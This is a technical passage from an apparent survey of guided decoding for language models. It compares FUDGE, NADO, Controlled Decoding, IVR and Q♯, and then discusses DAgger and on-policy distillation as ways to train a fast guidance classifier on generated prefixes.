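NADO's oracle in this experiment is FUDGE's own formality classifier, applied to finished translations. In effect, Meng and colleagues distilled FUDGE's guide into a new one, using its labels for text that the generator, Marian, wrote. Those labels add no information about formality beyond what the old guide had learned, but training on them can make the new guide better at predicting from a partial translation how formal Marian's finished translation will be.

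Meng and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the training text by retraining FUDGE's recurrent classifier on the same 80,000 translations. Without that test, the three points are at best an upper estimate of what the generator's own text contributes. They also didn't report variation between runs, and some of the visible edits are modest, such as a capital letter at the start of a sentence.

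NADO also leaves a small mismatch. Its guide learned from random samples, but Marian always chose the top token in the test. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) defines the generator's distribution as the one produced by running the model with the decoder's actual temperature, stopping rule and length limit. By that definition, "the generator's own text" means text generated with the settings the system will use.

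### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, connect FUDGE to reinforcement learning. They replace the yes-or-no attribute with a numerical reward for the finished text, and define the value V of a prefix as the average reward when the *unguided* generator finishes it. At each step, the decoder should choose the next-token distribution π that maximises

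λ · [average of V(prefix + x) under π − V(prefix)] − KL(π ‖ p)

The first part is the expected improvement from the next token, and the second is a penalty for departing from the generator. The solution is

π(x | prefix) ∝ p(x | prefix) · e^(λ · V(prefix + x))

Mudgal and colleagues prove that FUDGE's recipe leads to this solution if the training texts are rollouts of the generator. Their version, CD-FUDGE, labels each prefix with the reward of its finished text and minimises the squared error. The reward of one rollout is a noisy but unbiased estimate of V, so the training gradients are unbiased too. Convergence to the best guide also depends on conditions on the loss that may not hold for a neural network.

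The result applies to a narrower problem than the usual one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which balances average reward against divergence, both measured over whole texts. Controlled Decoding solves a separate problem at each token, and scores the token as if the rest of the text would be written without guidance. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive.

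They also propose an alternative called CD-Q, which doesn't need rollouts. Its target for an unfinished prefix is

target = Σ p(x | prefix) · V(prefix + x)

where the guide itself supplies the values on the right. Only at the end of a text does the actual reward take over. This is NADO's consistency equation in a bigger role, since here it carries the reward back from the last token to the first.

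CD-Q can learn from text written by anyone, because it averages over next tokens using the generator's probabilities instead of sampling endings from the generator. In principle, this removes label shift even when the corpus is human prose. Like FaRMA, CD-Q has no way to correct an overrated token that appears in no training text, though its average passes on less of the error than FaRMA's maximum does.

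In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q were about equally good at picking the better of two complete answers. They were right 62.9% and 63.1% of the time, well below the 70.9% of the reward model that supplied their training rewards. They differed when the goal was longer replies and the guide chose among whole blocks of tokens. CD-Q with 6 candidate blocks did about as well as picking the best of 50 complete replies, and CD-FUDGE did clearly worse. Mudgal and colleagues suspect this is because CD-FUDGE's length predictions were much noisier. The generator's own text gives the right labels on average, but with one sampled ending per prefix, those labels can still be too noisy to train the guide well.

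### Prefixes that guidance has shaped

Training on unguided samples leaves one gap, the shift in prefixes that guidance itself causes. For an exact guide at strength 1, guidance makes any prefix at most 1/p(a) times as likely, so the average error can grow by at most that factor on guided prefixes. But this limit guarantees nothing if only 1% of the generator's texts have the attribute, because an average error of 0.01 could then grow to 1.

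Similarly, Rohatgi and colleagues prove in general terms that a small average relative error on the generator's own prefixes isn't enough for any efficient algorithm to guarantee useful results. Their own guarantee requires the error to be small on prefixes from the exact guided distribution.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, therefore train the guide in rounds, a method they call Iterative Value Refinement (IVR):

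1. Sample four responses per prompt from the unguided generator and score each one with a reward model.
2. Give every prefix the score of its finished response, and train the guide by squared error.
3. Sample four new responses per prompt with the guide switched on, and train again on those.

For dialogue, the generator was a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the reward model and the guide each had about 1 billion. The decoder extended several candidate responses by a block of tokens at a time and used the guide to choose which to keep. The average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, the second round raised the reward less, from 4.25 to 4.3.

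With GPT-4 as the judge, the two-round system's dialogue responses beat the unguided generator's 77.52% of the time, compared with 64.85% for FUDGE and 72.45% for DPO, a common method of fine-tuning the generator itself. But the 77.52% is for the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the guided round contributed. Liu, Li and colleagues estimate that IVR also used eight times as much training compute as FUDGE.

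The rewards by round are more informative, although there was no control that used fresh *unguided* samples in the second round. With a single round, going from four to five samples per prompt helped only a little, so more unguided data would probably not have matched the second round. This is only partial evidence, because a second round doubles both the data and the training, which is a much bigger change than adding a fifth sample.

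### Which endings give the right label?

From the second round on, IVR uses the guide to steer the endings as well as the prefixes, so the labels reflect the guided system's results. Suppose that "The waiter was rude" leads to a positive text 10% of the time without guidance and 70% with it, while "The waiter was friendly" goes from 80% to 95%. The gap between their scores shrinks from 0.7 to 0.25, so a guide trained on the new labels would steer away from "rude" less strongly.

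Researchers seem to disagree about whether training the guide on the unguided generator's text is a mistake. Mudgal and colleagues define the value of a prefix by how the unguided generator would complete it. Liu, Li and colleagues define the optimal value by how an optimally guided generator would complete it, and describe unguided samples as a poor substitute. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconcile the two views in *Q♯*.

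They address the whole-text problem, which reward-based fine-tuning usually targets. The exact score for a prefix is (1/β) · ln(average of e^(β · reward)), where the average is over the unguided generator's endings. This score also equals the expected reward under optimal guidance minus a penalty for the steering. A guide can therefore learn the value of optimal guidance from unguided endings alone.

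Zhou and colleagues give an example with two openings. One always earns a reward of 0.1. The other earns 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing. At β = 10, the definitions give the second opening these scores:

| Method | Meaning of the score | Score of the risky opening |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | Average reward, unguided endings | 0.05 |
| IVR | Average reward, optimally guided endings | 1.00 |
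| Q♯ | Average reward, optimally guided endings, minus the penalty | 0.70 |

The safe opening scores 0.1 in every row. Controlled Decoding favors it because the method's score leaves out the improvement that later guidance will bring. IVR's definition includes that improvement but subtracts no penalty for the divergence it requires. Raising a 5% chance to near certainty takes a divergence of about ln 20, or 3.0, and a tenth of that is the 0.30 difference between the last two rows.

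FUDGE and NADO address exact conditioning on a yes-or-no attribute. In this case, the right score for a prefix is the probability that the unguided generator would complete it with the attribute, even if the prefix came from guided generation. Guided samples are useful for choosing which prefixes to learn from, but labels from guided endings reintroduce label shift unless training corrects for the guidance.

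NADO's importance weights make that correction. Because they are computed over the whole text, they also restore the prefixes' original frequencies, so a prefix that guidance made common appears often but gets little weight each time. A trainer could keep the emphasis on guided prefixes by computing the weight for each prefix's label from only the tokens that come after the prefix.

### Guided beginnings, unguided endings

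Q♯ gets both parts right without weights. It picks a random position, lets the guided generator write up to there, then switches the guide off and lets the generator finish alone. The guide trains on the prefixes from the switch onwards. Zhou and colleagues keep the data from all earlier rounds. They use the same idea as Ross and colleagues' imitation learning method, in which the learner visits the situations and the expert labels them.

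The Q♯ paper tests its method on mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model guided two 8-billion-parameter generators. The table compares Q♯ with a Controlled Decoding baseline on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Generator and test | Unguided accuracy | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | Divergence, Controlled Decoding | Divergence, Q♯ |
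|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is slightly more accurate and stays much closer to the generator. Most of the second advantage probably has nothing to do with guided prefixes. With yes-or-no rewards, the Q♯ rule multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 + s(e^β − 1), where s is its chance of success, and the Controlled Decoding rule multiplies it by e^(βs). Zhou and colleagues' usual setting corresponds to β = 10, where the two rules treat the same pair of scores very differently:

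| Chances of success | Odds factor, Controlled Decoding | Odds factor, Q♯ | Odds factor, exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 against 0.1 | 1,097 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.02 against 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2 |

Controlled Decoding applies extremely strong guidance on easy problems and almost none on difficult ones. Q♯ at β = 10 is almost the same as FUDGE trained on the generator's own text and used at strength 1. Zhou and colleagues treat FUDGE as different because it doesn't solve the whole-text reward problem, but for yes-or-no rewards little of that difference remains by β = 10.

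Comparing one training round with two shows the effect of guided prefixes more clearly. The second round raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH, and further rounds brought no major improvement. These are validation scores on a tenth of the training problems, so the GSM8K gain is about nine problems. As with IVR, the second round also added more data, and no control used extra unguided samples instead.

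Other choices mattered about as much or more. Scoring each candidate in a separate pass added about one point on both tests compared with scoring the vocabulary in one call. Training on every prefix after the switch, instead of only the first, added 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH.

A gain of about one point is plausible for these tasks. The generators already solved many of the problems unaided, so guidance didn't have to change their usual text much. Guided prefixes should matter more when the attribute is rare or the guidance is strong, but neither Q♯ nor IVR tested those conditions separately.

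### When guided endings make sense

IVR's labels are easier to defend if the only aim is a high reward. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* distinguishes two possible aims of guided decoding, maximising the reward and matching a distribution that stays close to the generator but leans towards higher rewards. For the first aim, it makes sense to value a token by how well the *guided* system will finish the text, since that system will write the rest. Reinforcement learning often improves a system this way, by estimating how well it currently does from each situation and then choosing better actions.

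IVR's block-by-block search belongs to this first kind, because it ranks candidates by the guide's score alone and doesn't penalize leaving the generator's distribution. Its improvement from round to round therefore doesn't conflict with the theory behind NADO and Q♯. But Liu, Li and colleagues also combine the new guide with the generator's probabilities, using a formula that assumes the second aim. In that case, the labels overstate the value of prefixes that need a lot of steering to succeed.

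### Guides trained on another generator's text

A guide trained for one generator can work with another, which suggests that an exact match between the generator and the training text isn't crucial. Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q guides for the smallest PaLM 2 model and used them, without retraining, on two larger ones, where they did about as well as picking the best of several complete responses. Liu, Li and colleagues trained a guide on text from a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and it raised the average reward by 11.8 for that model, 11.5 for a smaller one and 12.8 for a larger one.

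So label shift between related generators appears to be mild, at least for attributes like length and helpfulness. Both tests let the guide choose among blocks the generator had already written, which is more forgiving than changing every token's probability. They also provide little evidence about human text, which may differ from a generator's text far more than one Llama model's text differs from another's.

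Another generator's text can even work better. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one guide on responses from an ordinary Llama 3 and another on responses from an "uncensored" version. When the ordinary model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, the share of safe responses rose from 92.87% to 96.14% with its own guide and to 97.48% with the uncensored model's guide. The test had only 200 prompts, so the difference between the guides is about three responses and could be chance. But a real difference is plausible, because text from a model that seldom writes anything harmful contains few examples of harm for a guide to learn from.

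## Would distilling on generated prefixes close the gap?

Unlike other guides, a distilled guide can get training targets for any prefix, including generated ones, because the slow discriminator can score them. The fast discriminator therefore doesn't have to be trained only on film reviews. A developer could generate text with the guided generator, score it with the slow discriminator, and fit the fast discriminator to those scores.

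No published experiment appears to have tested distilling a guidance classifier on generated prefixes. The closest work is IVR, in which Liu, Li and colleagues retrain a guide on guided text, but their targets are the rewards of finished responses, not a teacher's score at each prefix. The evidence therefore has to come from imitation learning and the distillation of whole language models, and only some of it applies to guides.

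### DAgger

The idea goes back to DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed as a remedy for errors that can grow with the square of a task's length. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy its actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert gives the right action for every situation that the learner reached.
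4. These answers join all the earlier data, and the learner retrains on the whole collection.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the procedure keeps the learner that does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take over from the learner at a random share of the time steps. Otherwise, a poor first learner may fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

In a kart racing game, a simple controller learned to steer from a person's driving. Training on more of the person's laps didn't improve it, because the laps were nearly identical and included no recoveries from bad positions. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never had to get free.

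A third experiment is closer to guided decoding. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the image of each letter and its own guess at the previous one. It got 82% of letters right without the previous guess, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was small, probably because the program's own guesses made up only a small part of its input. Similarly, when a guide is used at moderate strength, the generator still mostly determines the next prefix.

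Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the learners has an excess cost of at most about uTε, where ε is the error of the best single learner on all the situations collected. The proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and the bound is only useful if one learner can match the expert in nearly every situation. The bound is also relative to the expert, so it doesn't guarantee good performance if the expert is wrong.

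### On-policy distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied the idea to text generators. In their method, GKD (Generalized Knowledge Distillation), a small language model writes a text, and a larger one gives its next-token probabilities at every position of that text. The small model trains to match them. The full loss mixes two kinds of text:

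loss = (1 − f) · (average of D over texts from a fixed dataset) + f · (average of D over texts from the student)

D is the divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token distributions, averaged over the positions in a text, and f is the share of training text that the student generates. At f = 0 training is ordinary distillation, and at f = 1 it is fully on-policy. No gradient passes through the sampling, which keeps training stable. The student has to write reasonably well from the start, so Agarwal and colleagues began with students they had already fine-tuned.

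The teacher was a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 and 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school arithmetic. In summarisation, on-policy training with 5% of the articles beat fixed-data distillation with all of them. In arithmetic, the best students were trained only on text they had generated themselves.

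These models are now old and small, but the method is widely used. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use on-policy distillation after pretraining.

The gains look large compared with the small exposure bias that He and colleagues measured. Capacity may explain part of the difference. A student 38 times smaller than its teacher can't match it on every text, and on-policy training concentrates the student's limited capacity on the texts it writes. A fast discriminator is also small, so it might benefit for the same reason.

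### Teachers on unfamiliar text

The student can write text that is unfamiliar to the teacher. In *DISTILLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-2 XL sometimes assigned a low loss to short wrong answers from the smallest GPT-2 and a high loss to longer correct ones.

Ko and colleagues also found that self-generated text doesn't always help. They scored students on five instruction-following tests by overlap with reference answers. Switching from fixed data to the student's own text lowered the score on three of the five tests with one loss function, but raised it on four with a reversed version of the same loss. With both losses, students did better when training started with fixed data and added student text only when the validation loss rose, ending at a share of 30% to 40%. Writing new text took up to 80% of the training time, so the researchers also stored and reused old texts, which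 made training 2.2 to 3.4 times as fast with little loss of quality.

*SWITCH* (Koo, Hwang et al., 2024) measured how the problem depends on answer length. A reliable teacher should give good student answers low losses, so the correlation between an answer's quality and its loss should be close to −1. It was −0.78 for answers of up to 10 tokens, −0.68 for 11 to 50 tokens and −0.59 for longer ones. Quality was again measured by overlap with a reference answer, which may explain some of this weakening, since a long answer can be good without resembling the reference. The paper's remedy is to have the teacher write the next token whenever teacher and student disagree by more than a threshold, which shrinks as the text grows. This strengthened the correlation for the longest answers to −0.69.

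### Adapting the teacher first

The clearest measurements come from mathematics. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teachers finish solutions that a student had started. They then adapted the teachers to these partial solutions and repeated the test. The table shows the average share of correct final answers across five competition benchmarks.

| Share of student's solution supplied | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek 7B, original | DeepSeek 7B, adapted |
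|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The student paired with Qwen3-4B solves 12.5% of the problems alone. Its teacher's lead over that score shrinks from 48.5 points to 9.9 when the teacher has to continue from the first nine-tenths of a student solution.

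The adaptation method, SPTA, cuts student solutions at random points, has the teacher continue from there, and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. The teacher's weights then stay fixed during ordinary on-policy distillation. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the student reached 35.3% when the teacher was adapted and 31.5% when it was not. Giving the teacher the same amount of reinforcement learning on whole problems raised the student only to 32.0%, so the student's prefixes seem to matter here. In the DeepSeek pairing, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student only from 29.6% to 30.2%. The student reached 33.2% with the adapted teacher and 32.4% with the teacher trained on whole problems. A third pairing gained 0.8 points, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could be chance.

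The original teachers are more reliable than their falling accuracy suggests. Even a good teacher has more trouble rescuing a solution that has already gone wrong, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run a control in which teachers continue their own partial solutions. Still, the adapted Qwen3-4B got more than twice as many answers right as the original from the same long prefixes, so many of the original's errors were avoidable.

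A language model that often fails after a bad prefix gives its student poor examples to follow. But a guide's teacher scores prefixes, and it should give a bad prefix a low score if the generator often fails after it.

### Filtering and backtracking

Other remedies leave the teacher as it is and change which of its signals reach the student. Gan and colleagues compare those signals with the outcome of each text. For a text of T tokens they compute

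G = (1/T) · Σ [ln p_teacher(token) − ln p_student(token)]

A positive G means training will, on the whole, make the text more likely. Their method, RA-OPD, keeps correct texts with a positive G and incorrect texts with a negative G, and drops the rest. It raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on seven mathematics benchmarks from 44.3% to 49.4%. On three code benchmarks, a smaller student improved from 55.0% to 59.0%.

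RA-OPD dropped 49% of the texts in one setting and 68% in another, mostly because the student sampled them from its own distribution. On average, such texts are more probable under the student than under any other model, so G tends to be negative even if the teacher is excellent. It was negative for 94% and 92% of the texts in the two settings. At least 88% of the dropped texts must therefore have been correct answers with a negative G. These texts were still useful for training, since a student trained only on the dropped kinds of text reached 43.4%, almost as high as with ordinary on-policy distillation and far above its starting point of 26.3%.

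Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the teacher's difficulty "reversed exposure bias". Part of their evidence is that teachers give the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does, which again one would expect from any teacher. Their method, MOTAB, checks the teacher's probability for each reasoning step the student writes. If that probability falls below a threshold, MOTAB goes back to the point before the sharpest drop and has the teacher write a correct continuation. The training text then contains the student's failed attempt, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction.

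With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, MOTAB averaged 66.6% on mathematics, against 59.4% for the best method that replaces bad steps immediately. Its advantage over ordinary on-policy distillation is much less clear. In the one direct comparison, with smaller models, it scored 33.75% against 32.91% on the 2024 AIME competition. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, that is a difference of two correct answers out of 240. On a broader mathematics test, it scored 79.0% against 79.2%.

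A simpler option is to train on only the first tokens of each text the student generates, as *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) does. This saves computation and should also avoid the long prefixes on which teachers are least reliable.

### The procedure for a guide

For Gemini, on-policy distillation would start from the trained slow and fast discriminators and repeat these steps:

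1. Generate texts with the current fast discriminator switched on, at the guidance strength and with the sampling rule that the finished system will use.
2. At every position, choose k plausible candidate tokens, run GPT-2 on each one, and have the slow discriminator score the resulting hidden state.
3. Add these scores to those from earlier rounds, and fit the fast discriminator to the whole collection.

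The loss is Gemini's distillation loss with more candidates:

loss = average over prefixes and candidates v of [slow logit(prefix + v) − fast logit(v | prefix)]²

The two discriminators share some weights in Gemini, so training the fast one would also change its teacher. A developer would have to freeze the shared weights or give the fast discriminator its own copy. It would probably also help to keep some of the original reviews in the training data, as GKD does when f is below 1, and to use weaker guidance in the first round, when the guide may still produce poor text.

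The candidates can be taken from GPT-2's own ranking. If they were the tokens that rank highest after guidance, a harmless word that the guide wrongly scores near zero would never receive a correction. Adding a few tokens from the guided ranking could catch overrated words further down GPT-2's list. Even so, nucleus sampling can leave hundreds of tokens to choose from, and 20 candidates would cover only some of them.

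Suppose that one round uses 10,000 texts of 50 tokens, with 20 candidates at each position:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 10,000 × 50 | 500,000 |
| Candidate scores | 500,000 × 20 | 10,000,000 |
| Passes needed just to write the texts | 10,000 × 50 | 500,000 |
| Extra passes | 10,000,000 − 500,000 | 9,500,000 |

The subtraction assumes that the token the decoder chose is always among the 20, so that its pass serves both purposes.

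This takes little compute. At about two arithmetic operations per weight, 10 million one-token passes through GPT-2 Large take roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. An A100 could do that in less than an hour, even at a few per cent of its peak speed, whereas Gemini's original training took about a day. Once a text exists, software can also process all 1,000 of its candidates in parallel, as long as each one has access only to its own prefix.

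The results also take little space. Ten million scores fit in 40 megabytes, and the half-million hidden states that the fast discriminator needs as inputs fit in about 1.3 gigabytes. Fitting can then run for many epochs without GPT-2. Scores from earlier rounds stay valid because the teacher doesn't change.

Steering directly with the slow discriminator, limited to 20 candidates, takes 1,000 passes per text, compared with 50 for the distilled classifier. One round of on-policy distillation therefore saves compute overall once the system has written about 10,000 texts, and three rounds do so after about 30,000. A system with many users would soon reach those numbers, but a small experiment may use less compute with the slow discriminator.

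### What carries over from language models

The case for on-policy distillation is strongest for errors where the fast discriminator fails to match its teacher. The discriminator currently has to imitate its teacher on prefixes and candidates that were not in its training data, and on-policy distillation would train it on both. This part of GKD's argument should hold for guides.

Distilling on generated prefixes may help a guide less than it helps a GKD student. A GKD student writes every token itself, so its mistakes can lead it into text quite unlike its training data. A guide outputs only scores, and the text comes from a generator that already writes fluently, so the prefixes should stay closer to ordinary text, at least when guidance is moderate. At strength 5, the guide has much more control over what comes next, so its situation is more like the GKD student's.

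Troshin and colleagues distilled a toxicity guide on human-written text, and the average maximum toxicity of its guided output was already close to the teacher's. This suggests that copying the teacher more closely could mainly have reduced the rare toxic continuations that the guide failed to prevent.

Some of the benefit might also come from having more targets per position rather than from generated prefixes. In GKD the teacher supplies probabilities for the whole vocabulary in a single pass, even on fixed data, whereas Gemini's student gets one target per position. Even without generated prefixes, scoring 20 candidates after each film-review prefix would give it 20 times as many targets and show it how the teacher ranks alternatives.

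The evidence on length applies only weakly to Gemini's sentiment samples. Zhang and colleagues worked with long chains of mathematical reasoning, where one false step can ruin everything after it. The sentiment samples are short, and a single mistake does less damage in them. The middle group in the experiment by Koo and colleagues, with 11 to 50 tokens, is a better match, and there the teacher's losses still tracked quality fairly well.

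### Copying a wrong teacher

On-policy distillation can't correct the teacher's own errors. The error in a fast discriminator's score has two parts:

fast score − true score = (fast score − slow score) + (slow score − true score)

The procedure reduces the first part on guided prefixes but does not change the second. In GKD the second part may be tolerable, because the teacher is a large language model fine-tuned for the task. Gemini's teacher learned its scores from film reviews, so it has much the same gap as its student, and a student that copied it perfectly would have all of its label shift.

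Copying the slow discriminator more closely can even make the steering worse. In the earlier example, "The waiter was", the right score for "young" is 0.5. If the slow discriminator gives it 0.9 and the fast one, through imperfect copying, gives it 0.6, then at strength 5 the generator writes "young" 9% of the time, compared with 4% under exact scores. A successful round of on-policy distillation lowers the distillation loss by moving the fast discriminator's score to 0.9, but that score is less accurate, and the generator then writes "young" 42% of the time.

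If the 20 candidates cover most of GPT-2's next-token probability, the developer can use their scores to test, with little extra computation, whether the teacher satisfies NADO's consistency equation. Under that equation, a prefix's score equals the average score one token later, weighted by GPT-2's probabilities. The test could also reveal some label shift, because a teacher that is right about human reviewers has in effect averaged over their next words instead of GPT-2's. Passing is weak evidence that the teacher's scores are accurate, because a teacher that gave every prefix 0.5 would also pass.

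A better response is to adapt the teacher before distilling, as SPTA does. Zhang and colleagues reward their teacher for reaching the right answer, but a guide's teacher should learn how often the generator produces text with the attribute. The developer could generate texts with guided beginnings and unguided endings, as in Q♯, label them with a separate classifier, and train the slow discriminator on those labels. Generating one ending of about 25 tokens for each of 10,000 prefixes takes about 250,000 passes, a small fraction of the compute needed to score the candidates.

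The developer could also skip the teacher and train the fast discriminator directly on those labels. But a good teacher's scores would probably be less noisy targets, as Troshin and colleagues suggest for their own guide. At each position, an adapted teacher could also score the 19 candidates that the generator didn't write, which would otherwise each need their own ending.

RA-OPD's filter would be a mistake at this stage. If a prefix has a true score of 0.7, three in ten of its endings should lack the attribute. The filter would drop those endings because they contradict a favourable score. Only endings with the attribute would remain, and the teacher would learn to score the prefix at 1.
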